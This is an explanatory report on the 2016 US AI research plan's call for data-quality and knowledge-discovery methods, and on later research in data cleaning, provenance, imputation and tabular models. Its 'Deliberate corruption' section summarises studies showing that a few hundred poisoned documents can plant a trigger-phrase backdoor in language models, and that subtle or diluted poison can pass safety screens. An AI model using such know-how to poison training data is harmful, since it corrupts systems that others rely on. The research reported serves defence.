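# Data-focused methods for knowledge discovery: the 2016 US AI research plan's request and what came of it

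## What the 2016 plan asked for and how later plans changed it

Knowledge discovery is the search for true, new and useful patterns in data, including the preparation and checking this requires. Examples include a hospital searching ten years of records for early signs of a disease and an astronomer using software to search millions of images for an unfamiliar kind of star. Both need a way to tell real patterns from mistakes in the data. In October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* made methods for this work a priority of federally funded research. The two paragraphs on these methods ("the 2016 item") come first among the research topics in Strategy 1, which covers long-term investment. They contain about eleven separate requests, most of them a single clause long.

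### Who wrote the plan and what it was for

The Council coordinates science policy across federal agencies for the White House. Its subcommittee on machine learning and AI ordered the plan in June 2016, and it came out on October 12, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. A NITRD task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, wrote the plan. The task force's other members came from agencies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy.

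The subcommittee had told the task force to steer federal money toward research that industry was unlikely to pay for. The economic argument was that companies together do too little research that is a public good, because anyone can use the result and no single company recovers the cost. The National Science and Technology Council listed this among the plan's assumptions and gave no figures for it. The task force also argued that some research takes longer than most companies will wait. Deep learning and the World Wide Web each took more than thirty years to grow from their foundations in the 1960s into products.

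Neither argument concerns data methods in particular, and one of the plan's own success stories offers evidence both for and against public funding. In 2003, NASA's Ames Research Center built a program that learned what normal spacecraft readings look like and flagged departures from them. A company licensed it in 2012 and tested it with Lockheed Martin on a military transport plane. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 on the test and got ten times that back almost immediately. The government paid for the early years, as the theory predicts. But a tool for spotting odd data proved profitable for a private firm, and the case for public funding is weaker where such tools are profitable from the start.

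The task force set no research agendas for individual agencies, leaving each to pursue the plan's objectives as its own mission and budget allowed. The 2016 item therefore has no budget line, deadline or test of success. Later research can be matched to it by subject, but the funding for that research will rarely be traceable to it.

### The requests, one by one

The item opens by referring to an earlier plan, NITRD's *The Federal Big Data Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which a separate steering group published that May. That plan's examples make several of the requests easier to follow.

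The task force's first request was for algorithms that can find "all the useful information hidden in big data", meaning collections far too large for people to read through. Physicists had done something similar when they found the signal of the Higgs boson in petabytes of measurements. But a large enough search also finds patterns that arise by chance. The Big Data group warned that a search can test millions of hypotheses at once. At the customary 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, a million false hypotheses would yield about 50,000 apparent discoveries.

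The plan next covers the veracity of data, meaning how far people can trust data to be correct, and the data's fitness for training an AI system. Records from a clinic for adults may be accurate but unsuitable for training a model to diagnose children. The Big Data group borrowed a scheme from the social sciences that divides trustworthiness into truthfulness, applicability, consistency and neutrality. Under this scheme, the clinic's records fail only on applicability.

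Data cleaning means finding wrong, duplicate or inconsistent entries and correcting or removing them, for instance by merging the files of a "J. Smith" and a "John Smith" who share an address and a birthday. The task force acknowledged that much research on data quality already existed, but asked for more efficient techniques and new ways to discover inconsistencies and anomalies. An inconsistency is a set of entries that cannot all be true, such as a discharge date earlier than the date of admission. An anomaly is an entry unlike the rest, and it may be an error or a discovery. A thermometer that reads thirty degrees above its neighbors may be broken, or it may be next to a fire, so a program that deletes every outlier will eventually delete real discoveries along with the errors.

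This is one reason for the request to incorporate human feedback. A curator might accept or reject the corrections a program proposes, and the program would learn from those decisions. The NITRD group pointed to Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers classify galaxies, as a case where people had noticed things that expert analysis missed.

Metadata is data that describes other data, such as its units, date, instrument or license. The Big Data group compared data without metadata to a library with an incomplete catalog, where nobody can tell what language a book is in or whether it is a book at all. The task force asked for methods that mine data and metadata at the same time. For example, a column of body temperatures with some values near 37 and others near 99 looks corrupt on its own, but a units field would show that they are ordinary temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

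The item's second paragraph covers heterogeneous data, meaning data of several types used together. A flood forecast, for example, might combine river-gauge readings, a terrain map, a network showing which streams feed which, and written reports from residents. The task force's list of types includes discrete and continuous numbers, text, spatial data, temporal data and graphs (networks of linked things). It called the study of such mixtures "multi-modality machine learning".

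The 2016 plan also asked researchers to determine how much data training requires, both at large scale and for the "long tail" of uncommon cases. A collection of skin photographs may have 100,000 images of ordinary moles and a dozen of one unusual tumor, and another 100,000 images of moles will do little to help a model recognize the tumor. The Big Data plan instead uses "long-tail data" to mean small, scattered datasets.

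Rare events are a harder version of the problem. A dam that has never failed has no failures in its records to count. The task force asked for ways to identify and process such events "beyond purely statistical approaches". An engineer would reason from what is known about water and concrete. The task force next asked for AI systems that use this kind of knowledge, working with knowledge sources as well as data sources. It defined knowledge sources as any information that explains the world and gave the law of gravity and social norms as examples. It wanted models and ontologies built into the learning process. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. If it records that a finch is a bird, a program that uses it to look for data on birds will also retrieve the file labeled "finches".

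Last, the task force asked for ways to learn effectively from little data when no large source exists. For example, if a disease has only forty known patients, no amount of funding for data collection can produce a large dataset.

The words "noisy", "incomplete" and "provenance" do not appear in the item, but they do appear under Strategy 5 of the National Science and Technology Council's plan, which covers shared datasets. The task force wrote there that real databases are prone to "inconsistent, incomplete, and noisy data" and called the capture of provenance critical. Noise is random error in measurements, and provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Imputation, the usual remedy for incomplete data, fills in missing values with estimates. Research on provenance and imputation clearly serves the item's purposes, but the explicit mandate for it is in Strategy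 5.

### The 2019 and 2023 versions

The first revision, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), appeared in June 2019 under the Trump administration. It changed the item only by adding a date and dropping a hyphen. The changes were small because the Council's Select Committee on AI, after receiving nearly 50 public responses, none of which called for removing a strategy, decided to keep the original text and put new material in shaded boxes above it. The committee warned that some of the old details might be out of date, so the unchanged wording is weak evidence that anyone had reassessed the eleven requests.

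The box above Strategy 1 made one relevant addition by naming "data provenance and quality" among the foundations of AI that had broad consensus for investment. This put provenance in the same strategy as the item. A list of agency programs shows that some of the money was by then going to the National Science Foundation's Harnessing the Data Revolution, which supports research on the foundations of data science, and to a data science plan at the National Institutes of Health. That November the government published NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* (2019), an account of the first three years.

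The Biden administration rewrote the item in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The update added efficient labeling to efficient cleaning. Labeling means attaching the right answer to each training example, such as "tumor" or "no tumor" to a scan. The update also added privacy and a request for ways to produce redacted data in fields where the originals are sensitive. The committee now tied data quality to "interpretable, reproducible algorithms", meaning methods whose workings people can follow and whose results others can reproduce. Most public responses to the revision had dealt with ethics, law, society or safety, which fits these additions.

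The committee replaced the general request about knowledge sources and ontologies with a description of a specific gap, the lack of a standard infrastructure for encoding knowledge. As an example of a remedy, it suggested an Open Knowledge Network, a public store of machine-readable facts that anyone can use. The 2023 plan also made the opening goal slightly less ambitious by no longer calling for algorithms to identify "all" the useful information in big data, as the 2016 plan had.

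The new item drops the requests to determine how much data training needs, to serve the long tail, to handle rare events and to learn from little data. The committee gave no reason. Foundation models may be part of it, since a model trained once on broad data often needs few further examples for a new task, and the same document discusses such models at length a page later. But that would hardly explain dropping rare events. Some concern about scarce data remains. The new item describes the lack of adequate and representative data in fields such as healthcare as a problem, and the introduction to Strategy 1 still expresses hope for networks that need less data to train.

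### Policy since 2024

The National Science and Technology Council revised the Big Data plan in November 2024 with *Innovating the Data Ecosystem*. Its interagency working group reported progress on several of the 2016 requests. Some data repositories were already using AI for quality control and anomaly detection, and the group saw opportunities to use generative AI to fill in missing data and map datasets onto ontologies. But it found that curation, the work of checking and documenting data before release, remained a "rate-limiting process" that delays sharing and is prone to human error, and that fitting data to common standards was still slow manual work.

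Some of what makes data fit for training, or "AI-ready", is plain, such as a file format that the software can open. But researchers had to find out by repeated testing how to correct for noise, or how much uncertainty in the labels a given use could tolerate. The group wrote that efforts to tune data to a model rested largely on "educated trial and error" and that the theoretical link between data and model performance needed more study. A small pilot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is consistent with this. Sheridan, Schneider and Klein (2025) had three data scientists assess three datasets from different fields and then interviewed them. The data scientists judged readiness by intuition, largely by how fast they could get from the raw file to a working machine learning pipeline. Three people are too few to generalize from, but data scientists like these would know of an accepted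 test if there were one.

The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 plan. In an April 2025 Federal Register notice, NITRD's coordination office asked the public how to rewrite it for the next three to five years, again with particular attention to areas that industry is unlikely to address. The notice lists many example topics, including hardware, robotics and AI for scientific discovery, but not methods for cleaning, checking or combining data. The office also invited suggestions beyond the list.

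Three months later the White House issued its AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in which it promised the new R&D plan and treated scientific data as a national asset. The administration recommended that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets their AI models use, and that funders weigh the value of an applicant's earlier datasets when reviewing new proposals. It also wanted minimum quality standards for biological, chemical, physical and other scientific data used in training. It asked the Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had ordered the 2016 plan, to recommend them. Such standards would be the most concrete answer yet to the old question of whether data are fit for training.

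Neither the R&D plan nor the standards seem to have been published. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, a web page with 333 of the public's replies, describes the plan only in the future tense. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) fulfills a separate requirement of the CHIPS and Science Act, and strategies for particular technologies are to follow it. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, published the same month, mentions an AI plan the White House "still owes", which is probably one of those strategies rather than the R&D plan.

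More has come of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is a Department of Energy (DOE) program to build a shared AI platform for science from federal datasets and the national laboratories' computers. The order requires metadata and provenance tracking for the data added to the platform. The clearest data product so far is the Genesis data card, a template with supporting software for documenting datasets in a uniform way, which a group of researchers released in July 2026. DOE now lists it in its guidance beside similar cards for tools, models and AI agents. The department sets minimum requirements for the cards and advises laboratories to capture metadata and provenance automatically where they can, because few scientists will document thousands of datasets by hand.

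A card makes a dataset easier to find and judge, but it does not correct wrong entries, and much of the data is not yet ready for a card. In August 2026 the White House science office published a report on AI and discovery, *Science: A New Golden Age*. According to the Data Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for better government data, the office conceded in the report that much of the nation's most valuable scientific data is still inaccessible or uncurated.

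## Finding errors in data and tracing where data came from

In data cleaning, working out what a wrong entry should have been is usually harder than finding it, as a small table shows. Suppose a health department holds these three inspection records:

| Record | Business | City | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bakery | Chicago | 60608 |
| 2 | Grocery | Chicago | 60608 |
| 3 | Café | Cicero | 60608 |

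A ZIP code normally belongs to one city, so a program that applies the rule "ZIP determines city" will find a conflict. The rule doesn't show which cell is wrong. The café may be in Chicago and have the wrong city entered, or it may be in Cicero, a neighboring town with the ZIP code 60804, and have the wrong ZIP code.

### Where the tools stood in 2016

In *Detecting Data Errors*, Abedjan, Chu and colleagues (2016) tested eight cleaning tools on five datasets, including MIT's purchasing records and a twenty-year log of animals trapped by biologists. They checked the results against corrected versions of all or part of each dataset. On average, a single tool had a precision of 47 percent, so fewer than half of the cells it flagged were wrong. Its recall was 36 percent, so it missed nearly two thirds of the errors. If anything, these figures overstate the tools' accuracy, because the researchers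 tuned the tools against the correct answers.

Running all the tools together caught more errors but raised many more false alarms. In the animal log, the combined tools found 57 percent of the errors, but only 13 percent of the cells they flagged were wrong. Most errors there were valid values in the wrong place. A real species name attached to the wrong animal, for example, breaks no spelling or format rule, and often only an expert would notice it. Abedjan and colleagues did not test automatic correction because organizations rarely allowed it.

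### Weighing the evidence for a correction

Earlier repair programs mostly relied on one kind of evidence. Some changed the fewest cells needed to make the data satisfy every rule. That principle can't settle the café's case, since changing either the city or the ZIP code takes one edit. In real inspection data from Chicago, two of three records for one restaurant had the wrong ZIP code, and the repair with the fewest changes overwrote the correct one.

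Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues (2017), in *HoloClean*, built a program that combines several kinds of evidence. For each suspect cell, HoloClean first lists candidate values, keeping those that appear often enough alongside the other values in the row. Chicago appears in two of the three records with ZIP code 60608, so it passes a threshold of one half. The program then adds up the evidence for each candidate: how often it occurs with the rest of the row, whether it would break a rule, whether a reference list supports it, and whether it is the value someone originally entered. HoloClean learns most of the weights from cells that it takes to be clean. If s(v) is the total for candidate v, the probability of v is

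P(v) = exp(s(v)) / the sum of exp(s(u)) over all candidates u.

Suppose, using invented weights, that Chicago gets 0.5 from the frequencies, 0.7 from the rule and 0.8 from a postal list, for a total of 2.0, and Cicero gets 1.0 for being the original entry. Chicago's probability is then e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent, so the program changes the city. It would do this even if the café were in Cicero, because Cicero's ZIP code, 60804, appears nowhere in these three rows and so is never a candidate for the ZIP cell. A larger table with other Cicero businesses could include that code.

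On four datasets with between 1,000 and two million rows, about 90 percent of HoloClean's repairs were correct, and it fixed about 76 percent of the errors. Its average F1 score, which combines these two measures and equals 1 for a perfect result, was above 0.8, compared with less than 0.35 for the older methods. The evidence is weaker for the two largest datasets because the researchers checked only samples of 2,000 and 2,500 cells. Adding a list of US ZIP codes and cities improved the scores by less than 1 percent because the list covered few of the errors.

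People can also use the probabilities to decide which repairs to check. Repairs that HoloClean rated 70 to 80 percent likely to be correct were wrong 24 percent of the time, about as often as the rating implies. Those rated 50 to 60 percent were wrong 58 percent of the time, so the probabilities were too high for the program's least certain repairs. Rekatsinas and colleagues received funding from the US defense research agency DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and a Canadian research council, and also from Intel, Toshiba, Thomson Reuters and the Moore Foundation.

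### Spreading a few human judgments across a table

With HoloClean, someone has to write the rules. *Raha* (Mahdavi, Abedjan and colleagues, 2019) replaces most of that work by having a person check about 20 rows for errors. It runs many error detectors with many settings and records whether each one flags a given cell (1) or not (0). In the example, the ZIP rule flags all three cities, since any of them might be wrong. A check for rare values and a comparison with a postal list each flag only Cicero. The cities in records 1 and 2 therefore have the pattern 1-0-0, and the city in record 3 has 1-1-1.

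Raha groups the cells in each column by these patterns and picks rows for a person to label that cover as many groups as possible. If the person marks the city in record 1 as correct, the city in record 2 gets the same label. If the person marks Cicero as wrong, every other city in its group is also marked wrong, which might be hundreds of cells in a table of 90,000 rows. Raha then trains a classifier for each column to judge the groups that nobody labeled. Some of the copied labels will be wrong, because a group can contain both correct and incorrect cells.

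With 20 labeled rows per dataset, Raha achieved F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.99 on seven datasets and beat every stand-alone tool in the comparison. Raha only detects errors, but in *Semi-Supervised Data Cleaning with Raha and Baran*, Mahdavi and Abedjan combined it with a second program, Baran, which learns corrections from a few examples. This comes close to what the 2016 plan meant by incorporating human feedback.

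### Language models as cleaners

A large language model may not need rules or labels. Its training text probably included the fact that ZIP code 60608 is in Chicago, and it can use that to correct the table. But a company's private customer codes don't appear in any training text, so a model that scores well on public data may not do as well on private data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning or Recalling?* with eight models, four commercial and four open-weight. They made copies of standard data-cleaning benchmarks about hospitals, films and beers, replacing the real names with invented ones and keeping the errors in the same places. They gave the models 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital, film or brewery, so that the models could not copy an answer from a duplicate record.

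The typical error in the hospital data is a letter replaced by an x, as in "Chicxgo". The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a repair score of 0.88 on names and locations, which fell to 0.16 when meaningless syllables replaced the real names. It still found most of the errors, with a detection score of 0.73. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since nobody can restore a missing digit in a random phone number.

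The film data allows a cleaner comparison. Some cells held three consecutive years instead of one, and the middle year was correct 88 percent of the time. DeepSeek chose correctly for 91 percent of real films and 18 percent of films with invented titles, although the years to choose from were the same. The prompt didn't say which year to prefer, so a person who had never heard of the films would also have had to guess. Even so, scores on famous films are a poor guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar records.

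A language model's outside knowledge can also introduce errors when it cleans data. Yang and colleagues deliberately assigned films the wrong director, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and treated the assigned name as the value to keep. Under an ordinary cleaning prompt, the commercial models replaced 68 to 100 percent of these directors with the real ones. When the prompt told them to trust the table, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none of 57, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max still replaced 23. The models changed cities much less often. Such replacements are a risk in research, where a new result may contradict accepted beliefs. The researchers ran the commercial models with reasoning off or set low, and did not test Claude or Gemini, so better results may be possible.

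Models can also make mistakes by relying on other values in the row that are wrong. If the café's ZIP code is wrong, a model that uses it to check the city will replace a correct city with a wrong one. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026) calls this context contamination.

Letting a model act as an agent that runs code and looks things up has not solved these problems. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compared seven setups on financial, clinical and environmental data over 126 runs. On data with planted errors, a conventional profiling program with no language model detected errors best, with an F1 score of 0.561, compared with 0.421 for the best agent. That agent made no harmful changes, but also no direct repairs.

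*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tested agents that could repeatedly edit a corrupted training set and see how well a model trained on it performed. The agents reduced the damage in two of three datasets but never undid all of it. They struggled most with errors that show only across many rows. For example, if one inspector's scores drifted upward over a year, each score might still look reasonable on its own.

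Cost is another obstacle, because users must pay for every row the model reads, including those in each new batch. The survey *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper approach in which the model writes detection rules that ordinary software then applies. *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole cleaning programs. A language model receives a small hand-corrected sample, writes Python code and revises it until it works on the sample. Each change has a guard, a condition that must hold before the code can alter a cell. The finished program needs no further model calls, and it beat four other cleaners on five of six benchmarks.

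Yang and colleagues also tested TabClean. On names and locations, it was nearly perfect for the hospital and beer data, even after renaming, because it had access to the whole table and its repeated records. It scored almost nothing on the film data, where the answers lay outside the table. In Rayyan, a benchmark of medical article records, they found that the supposedly correct version contained dates that a spreadsheet seems to have scrambled, turning 1/1/13 into 1/13/01. Of the 461 repairs for which TabClean got credit, 94 percent reproduced this mistake. DeepSeek got no credit for changing a garbled journal number to the one in the PubMed database, because the answer key was wrong there too.

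### Wrong labels and the value of cleaning

Wrong labels are also common in benchmarks outside data cleaning. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular test sets and found that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average. It used an algorithm called confident learning to flag examples where a trained model's confident prediction disagreed with the given label, and people then checked the flagged examples. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models, so the benchmarks had still been useful for choosing between them. But errors of this size matter more as scores approach 100 percent, where a one-point gap between two models may be due entirely to the faulty labels.

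Later searches use stronger models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses agreement between models to flag bad labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. This recovered most of the errors that confident learning had found and identified many more. The same approach, using two language models, found suspect items in tests of general knowledge, science and programming. It carries some risk of circularity, because deleting the questions that models get "wrong" will raise models' scores. The researchers reduced this risk by using different models for cleaning and for the later evaluation, but different models can make the same mistakes.

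Whether cleaning data improves the models trained on it depends on the errors and the cleaning method. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025), none of ten kinds of model did better when trained on contaminated data than on the cleaned version. This shows that errors do harm, but not that automatic cleaning can undo the harm.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) provides better evidence on that point, using measurements that software had extracted from scientific papers. A model trained on error-free data was typically off by a factor of about 1.36. With 15 percent of the values wrong, the factor rose to 1.50, and layered cleaning brought it back to 1.37. On error-free data, the cleaning still flagged 4.5 percent of the records, and removing them raised the factor slightly, to 1.38. Sending doubtful records to a person, or giving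 them less weight, is therefore safer than deleting them.

The wrong data treatment can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares four treatments of ten datasets, using models already trained on many tables. Three treatments each averaged about 84 percent accuracy. The fourth averaged 81 percent, and on one dataset it was 22 points below the best treatment.

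Data cleaning works least well on errors that follow a pattern. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) describes a program that searches for the most damaging errors to insert into a dataset. On a dataset about employees, with a 25 percent limit on errors, either wrong labels or biased selection lowered every cleaning method's score to below 0.45, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Missing values did similar harm at about twice that limit.

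### Provenance as a calculation

When a data source turns out to be bad, its users need to know which results depended on it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) describes an exact way to find out for database queries. Each source record gets a letter, and each result gets an expression made from those letters. A plus sign joins alternative ways to derive the result, and a multiplication sign joins records that must be used together.

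Suppose a query lists all businesses in Chicago, and the café is on the list. A business license, a, places it there directly. Record 3, b, gives its ZIP code as 60608, and a postal table, c, places that ZIP code in Chicago. The café's entry then carries the annotation

a + b·c.

If the department withdraws record 3 because the ZIP code was a typing error, b is set to 0 and the annotation becomes a + 0·c = a, so the license alone keeps the café on the list. If the city also withdraws the license, the total is 0 and the café drops off the list. Neither change requires running the query again. Setting all three letters to 1 gives 1 + 1·1 = 2, the number of separate ways to derive the result.

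This works because a basic query consists of a few operations, such as selecting, combining and merging records, and each has a known effect on the annotation. Queries that involve averages or the word "not" need extensions to the method. Training a neural network produces no such formula. Every example slightly changes a huge number of weights, by amounts that depend on the examples before it, so there is no single term to set to 0. The sure way to learn what one document contributed is to retrain the model without it, which takes far too much computation for a large model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect without retraining, but the estimates are rough for large networks.

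Current tracing tools find text that matches a model's response, which is easier than finding the text that caused it. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's open models and finds long passages that appear word for word in its training text, usually within seconds. A match shows only that the model had access to the passage. The tool misses paraphrases, and it works only where the training text is open to search. It can still help rule out the possibility that a model saw particular data in training. Yang and colleagues searched the training text of one of these models for their benchmark tables and found only fragments of the hospital table, in a software bug report and some documentation.

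### Licenses and machine-readable descriptions

Even basic facts about a dataset's origin are often missing. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Longpre and colleagues reported in *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024) that popular hosting sites omitted the license more than 70 percent of the time and had error rates above 50 percent. The license on the site was often more permissive than the one the creators had chosen, so a company could check the listed license and still break the creators' terms.

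A common format for metadata makes such facts easier to record and search. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, uses a machine-readable file to list a dataset's license, its files, and the meaning and type of each column. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate these files for hundreds of thousands of datasets. A researcher could use them to search for restaurant inspection data that includes a ZIP code column and allows commercial use. Croissant partly meets the 2016 plan's request to mine data and metadata together, as do the data cards and provenance rules of the Genesis Mission. But a file generated from a site's records will repeat any mistake in them, including a wrong license.

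### Deliberate corruption

Raha and HoloClean are designed to find accidental errors. An attacker can choose errors that such methods are unlikely to catch, and may need very few of them. In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

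About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it, even though the poison made up only about 0.00016 percent of its training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The experiment tested a fairly harmless behavior in models much smaller than today's best, so it doesn't show how many documents a more dangerous attack on a leading model would take.

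A filter could easily catch pages of gibberish, but other poisoned data looks harmless. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training examples can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves can create a hidden trigger when combined with clean ones. A screen that checks each example separately would miss this effect.

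## Learning from mixed, incomplete and scarce data

Data can be hard to learn from even when every value is correct. A forester mapping tree species may have images from several satellites, with gaps where clouds hid the ground, and only a few hundred spots where someone has identified the trees on foot. The 2016 plan listed mixed data types, missing values and small samples as separate problems, but a single project often has all three.

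### Combining different kinds of data

The raw numbers in a photograph and a radar scan of the same field have little in common. Researchers usually combine such data by giving each type its own encoder, a neural network that turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts the encoders until vectors from different instruments can be compared and merged. Much of this training needs no human labels, because the program hides part of the data, predicts it from the rest, and adjusts the networks to reduce the error. To predict a hidden radar scan from photographs, the model has to detect conditions that affect both, such as whether the field is flooded.

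*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Earth's land surface. The model, built at Google, takes in a year of optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, optical and thermal images from Landsat, and radar from Sentinel-1, which works through cloud. For each ten-meter square of ground, it produces an embedding, a vector of 64 numbers that summarizes the year. In training, the model had to reconstruct withheld images from these embeddings, along with measurements it never received as inputs, including tree heights, elevation, rainfall and changes in groundwater. The part that does the reconstruction also gets the date and, for some instruments, the viewing geometry, so the embedding can describe the ground rather than the circumstances of the measurement.

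A second training task deals with gaps. One copy of the model sees all the images, while another loses some of them at random, or half the year, and sometimes all the radar or all the Landsat images. If u and v are the two copies' embeddings, each of length 1, the penalty for disagreement is

(1 − u·v) / 2,

which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The model therefore learns to give a place nearly the same embedding whether or not a satellite was working that month.

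Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops in Ethiopia and oil palm plantations worldwide. For each task they trained only a very simple model on top of the embeddings. They compared the results with three hand-designed ways of summarizing satellite data, three other learned models (SatCLIP, Prithvi and Clay), and basic controls such as a place's coordinates. With between 49 and 300 labeled examples per class, AlphaEarth's error was on average 23.9 percent lower than that of the best alternative for each task. With ten examples per class the reduction was 10.4 percent, and with one it was about 4 percent. AlphaEarth was built for problems with few labels, but its advantage shrank as the number of labels fell.

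The results also varied by task. AlphaEarth explained 58 percent of the variation in how much water evaporates from land and plants, while no other method explained more than 20 percent. It had no clear lead on Ethiopian crops. To identify trees as well as SatCLIP, it needed about 100 times as many training observations, perhaps because its input doesn't include location. Google warns that the 64 numbers have no meaning individually, so a map made from them may be accurate without showing why one forest differs from another.

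Google released AlphaEarth's embeddings but not the model, so users can't retrain it for their own task. *OlmoEarth* (2025) compared an open model with AlphaEarth on five tasks. The results were mixed with simple classifiers, but the open model outperformed AlphaEarth on all five after it was retrained on each task.

Google's only later version seems to be a minor update that added Antarctica to the training data and barely changed the test scores. Google's rivals have moved faster. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported that their largest model had a combined score of 0.608 on AlphaEarth's own 15 tasks, compared with 0.560 for AlphaEarth. In October 2026 the Allen Institute for AI released another open model, whose embeddings scored highest on 20 of 27 tests against AlphaEarth and TESSERA v2, according to the institute's *OlmoEarth v1.3*. Each group ran its own comparison,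 so the exact ranking is uncertain. Which model is best may not matter much, since *Better Together* (2026) found that combining embeddings from several models beat the best single model on four of six tasks.

A company paid to build AlphaEarth, but public agencies in Europe, the United States and Japan paid to collect the satellite data. The final training run of the newest OlmoEarth would cost about $2,720 in rented computing, so the model is now cheaper than the data.

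### Why values are missing

AlphaEarth's training assumes that gaps in the record are largely unrelated to the ground beneath them. In other data, the reason for a gap can bias the results. Suppose a clinic has fifty healthy patients with an average blood pressure of 120 and fifty ill patients with an average of 160, so the true mean is 140. Statisticians distinguish three ways readings can go missing.

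If a computer fault erases 25 readings chosen by chance, the values are *missing completely at random*. The remaining 75 will still average about 140.

Now suppose that half of the ill patients miss their appointments, and that their pressures average the same as those of the ill patients who come. The observed mean is

(50 × 120 + 25 × 160) / 75 = 133.3.

If the clinic recorded who was ill, it can fix this by counting each ill patient's reading twice, which brings the mean back to 140. Values are called *missing at random* when, as here, the pattern of gaps depends only on information that the clinic has. The name is misleading, since the gaps do follow a pattern.

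If nobody recorded who was ill, the values are *missing not at random*, because high readings are more likely to be absent and nothing else in the data explains why. The clinic's table of 75 readings and 25 blanks would be the same if the absent patients had averaged 133.3 and there were no bias. No imputation method can distinguish these two situations, so someone would have to find some of the absent patients and measure them.

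Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) write in *Imputation for prediction* that real gaps are usually assumed to be of this last kind, for which most imputation methods are invalid. But they found that accurate imputation matters little when the goal is prediction. They deleted 20 or 50 percent of the values in 19 datasets at random, filled the gaps with four methods ranging from a plain average to a random forest, and trained three kinds of model on the results. They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the imputation score by 0.1 typically raised the prediction score by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, switching from the worst imputation to the best raised the prediction score by about 0.0075.

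Adding columns that recorded which values were missing often helped more and took less computation. This improved predictions even though the gaps were random and carried no information, probably because the model could then treat guesses differently from measurements. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made high values more likely to be missing, better imputation helped even less. Without the extra columns, it made XGBoost slightly worse on average. Filling gaps with the average may have done well here because it repeats the same number in every gap, which lets the model distinguish guesses from measurements.

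*IMAGIC-500* (2025), a test on 500,000 records from an imaginary country, found a clear correlation between better imputation and better classification. This seems to point the other way, but a clear correlation can come with a small effect. Le Morvan and Varoquaux also found that better imputation usually went with better prediction, and they measured how much prediction improved.

Imputation still matters for knowledge discovery. A model that predicts heart attacks may work around the clinic's gaps, but a researcher who reports an average blood pressure of 133.3 is wrong. Newer tools don't remove the difficulty. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes neural networks trained on artificial tables to fill gaps. On a benchmark of 42 small tables, several versions trained for a particular kind of non-random gap filled that kind most accurately. But a user has to know why the values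 are missing to choose the right version.

### Predictions from small tables

A conventional program such as XGBoost learns each new table from scratch, so it has little data to learn from when the table has only 200 rows. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, learns patterns common to many tables before it is given a new one. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it only on artificial tables, around 100 million of them.

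To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers in at the top and passes them along the links, each of which transforms them, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree. Some points in the network become the table's columns, and one becomes the column to predict. The program then hides some entries in that column, and TabPFN learns to predict them from the other rows. To use the finished model on real data, a hospital gives it a table of patients, some with known outcomes and some without. The model fills in the unknown outcomes in one pass, without further training.

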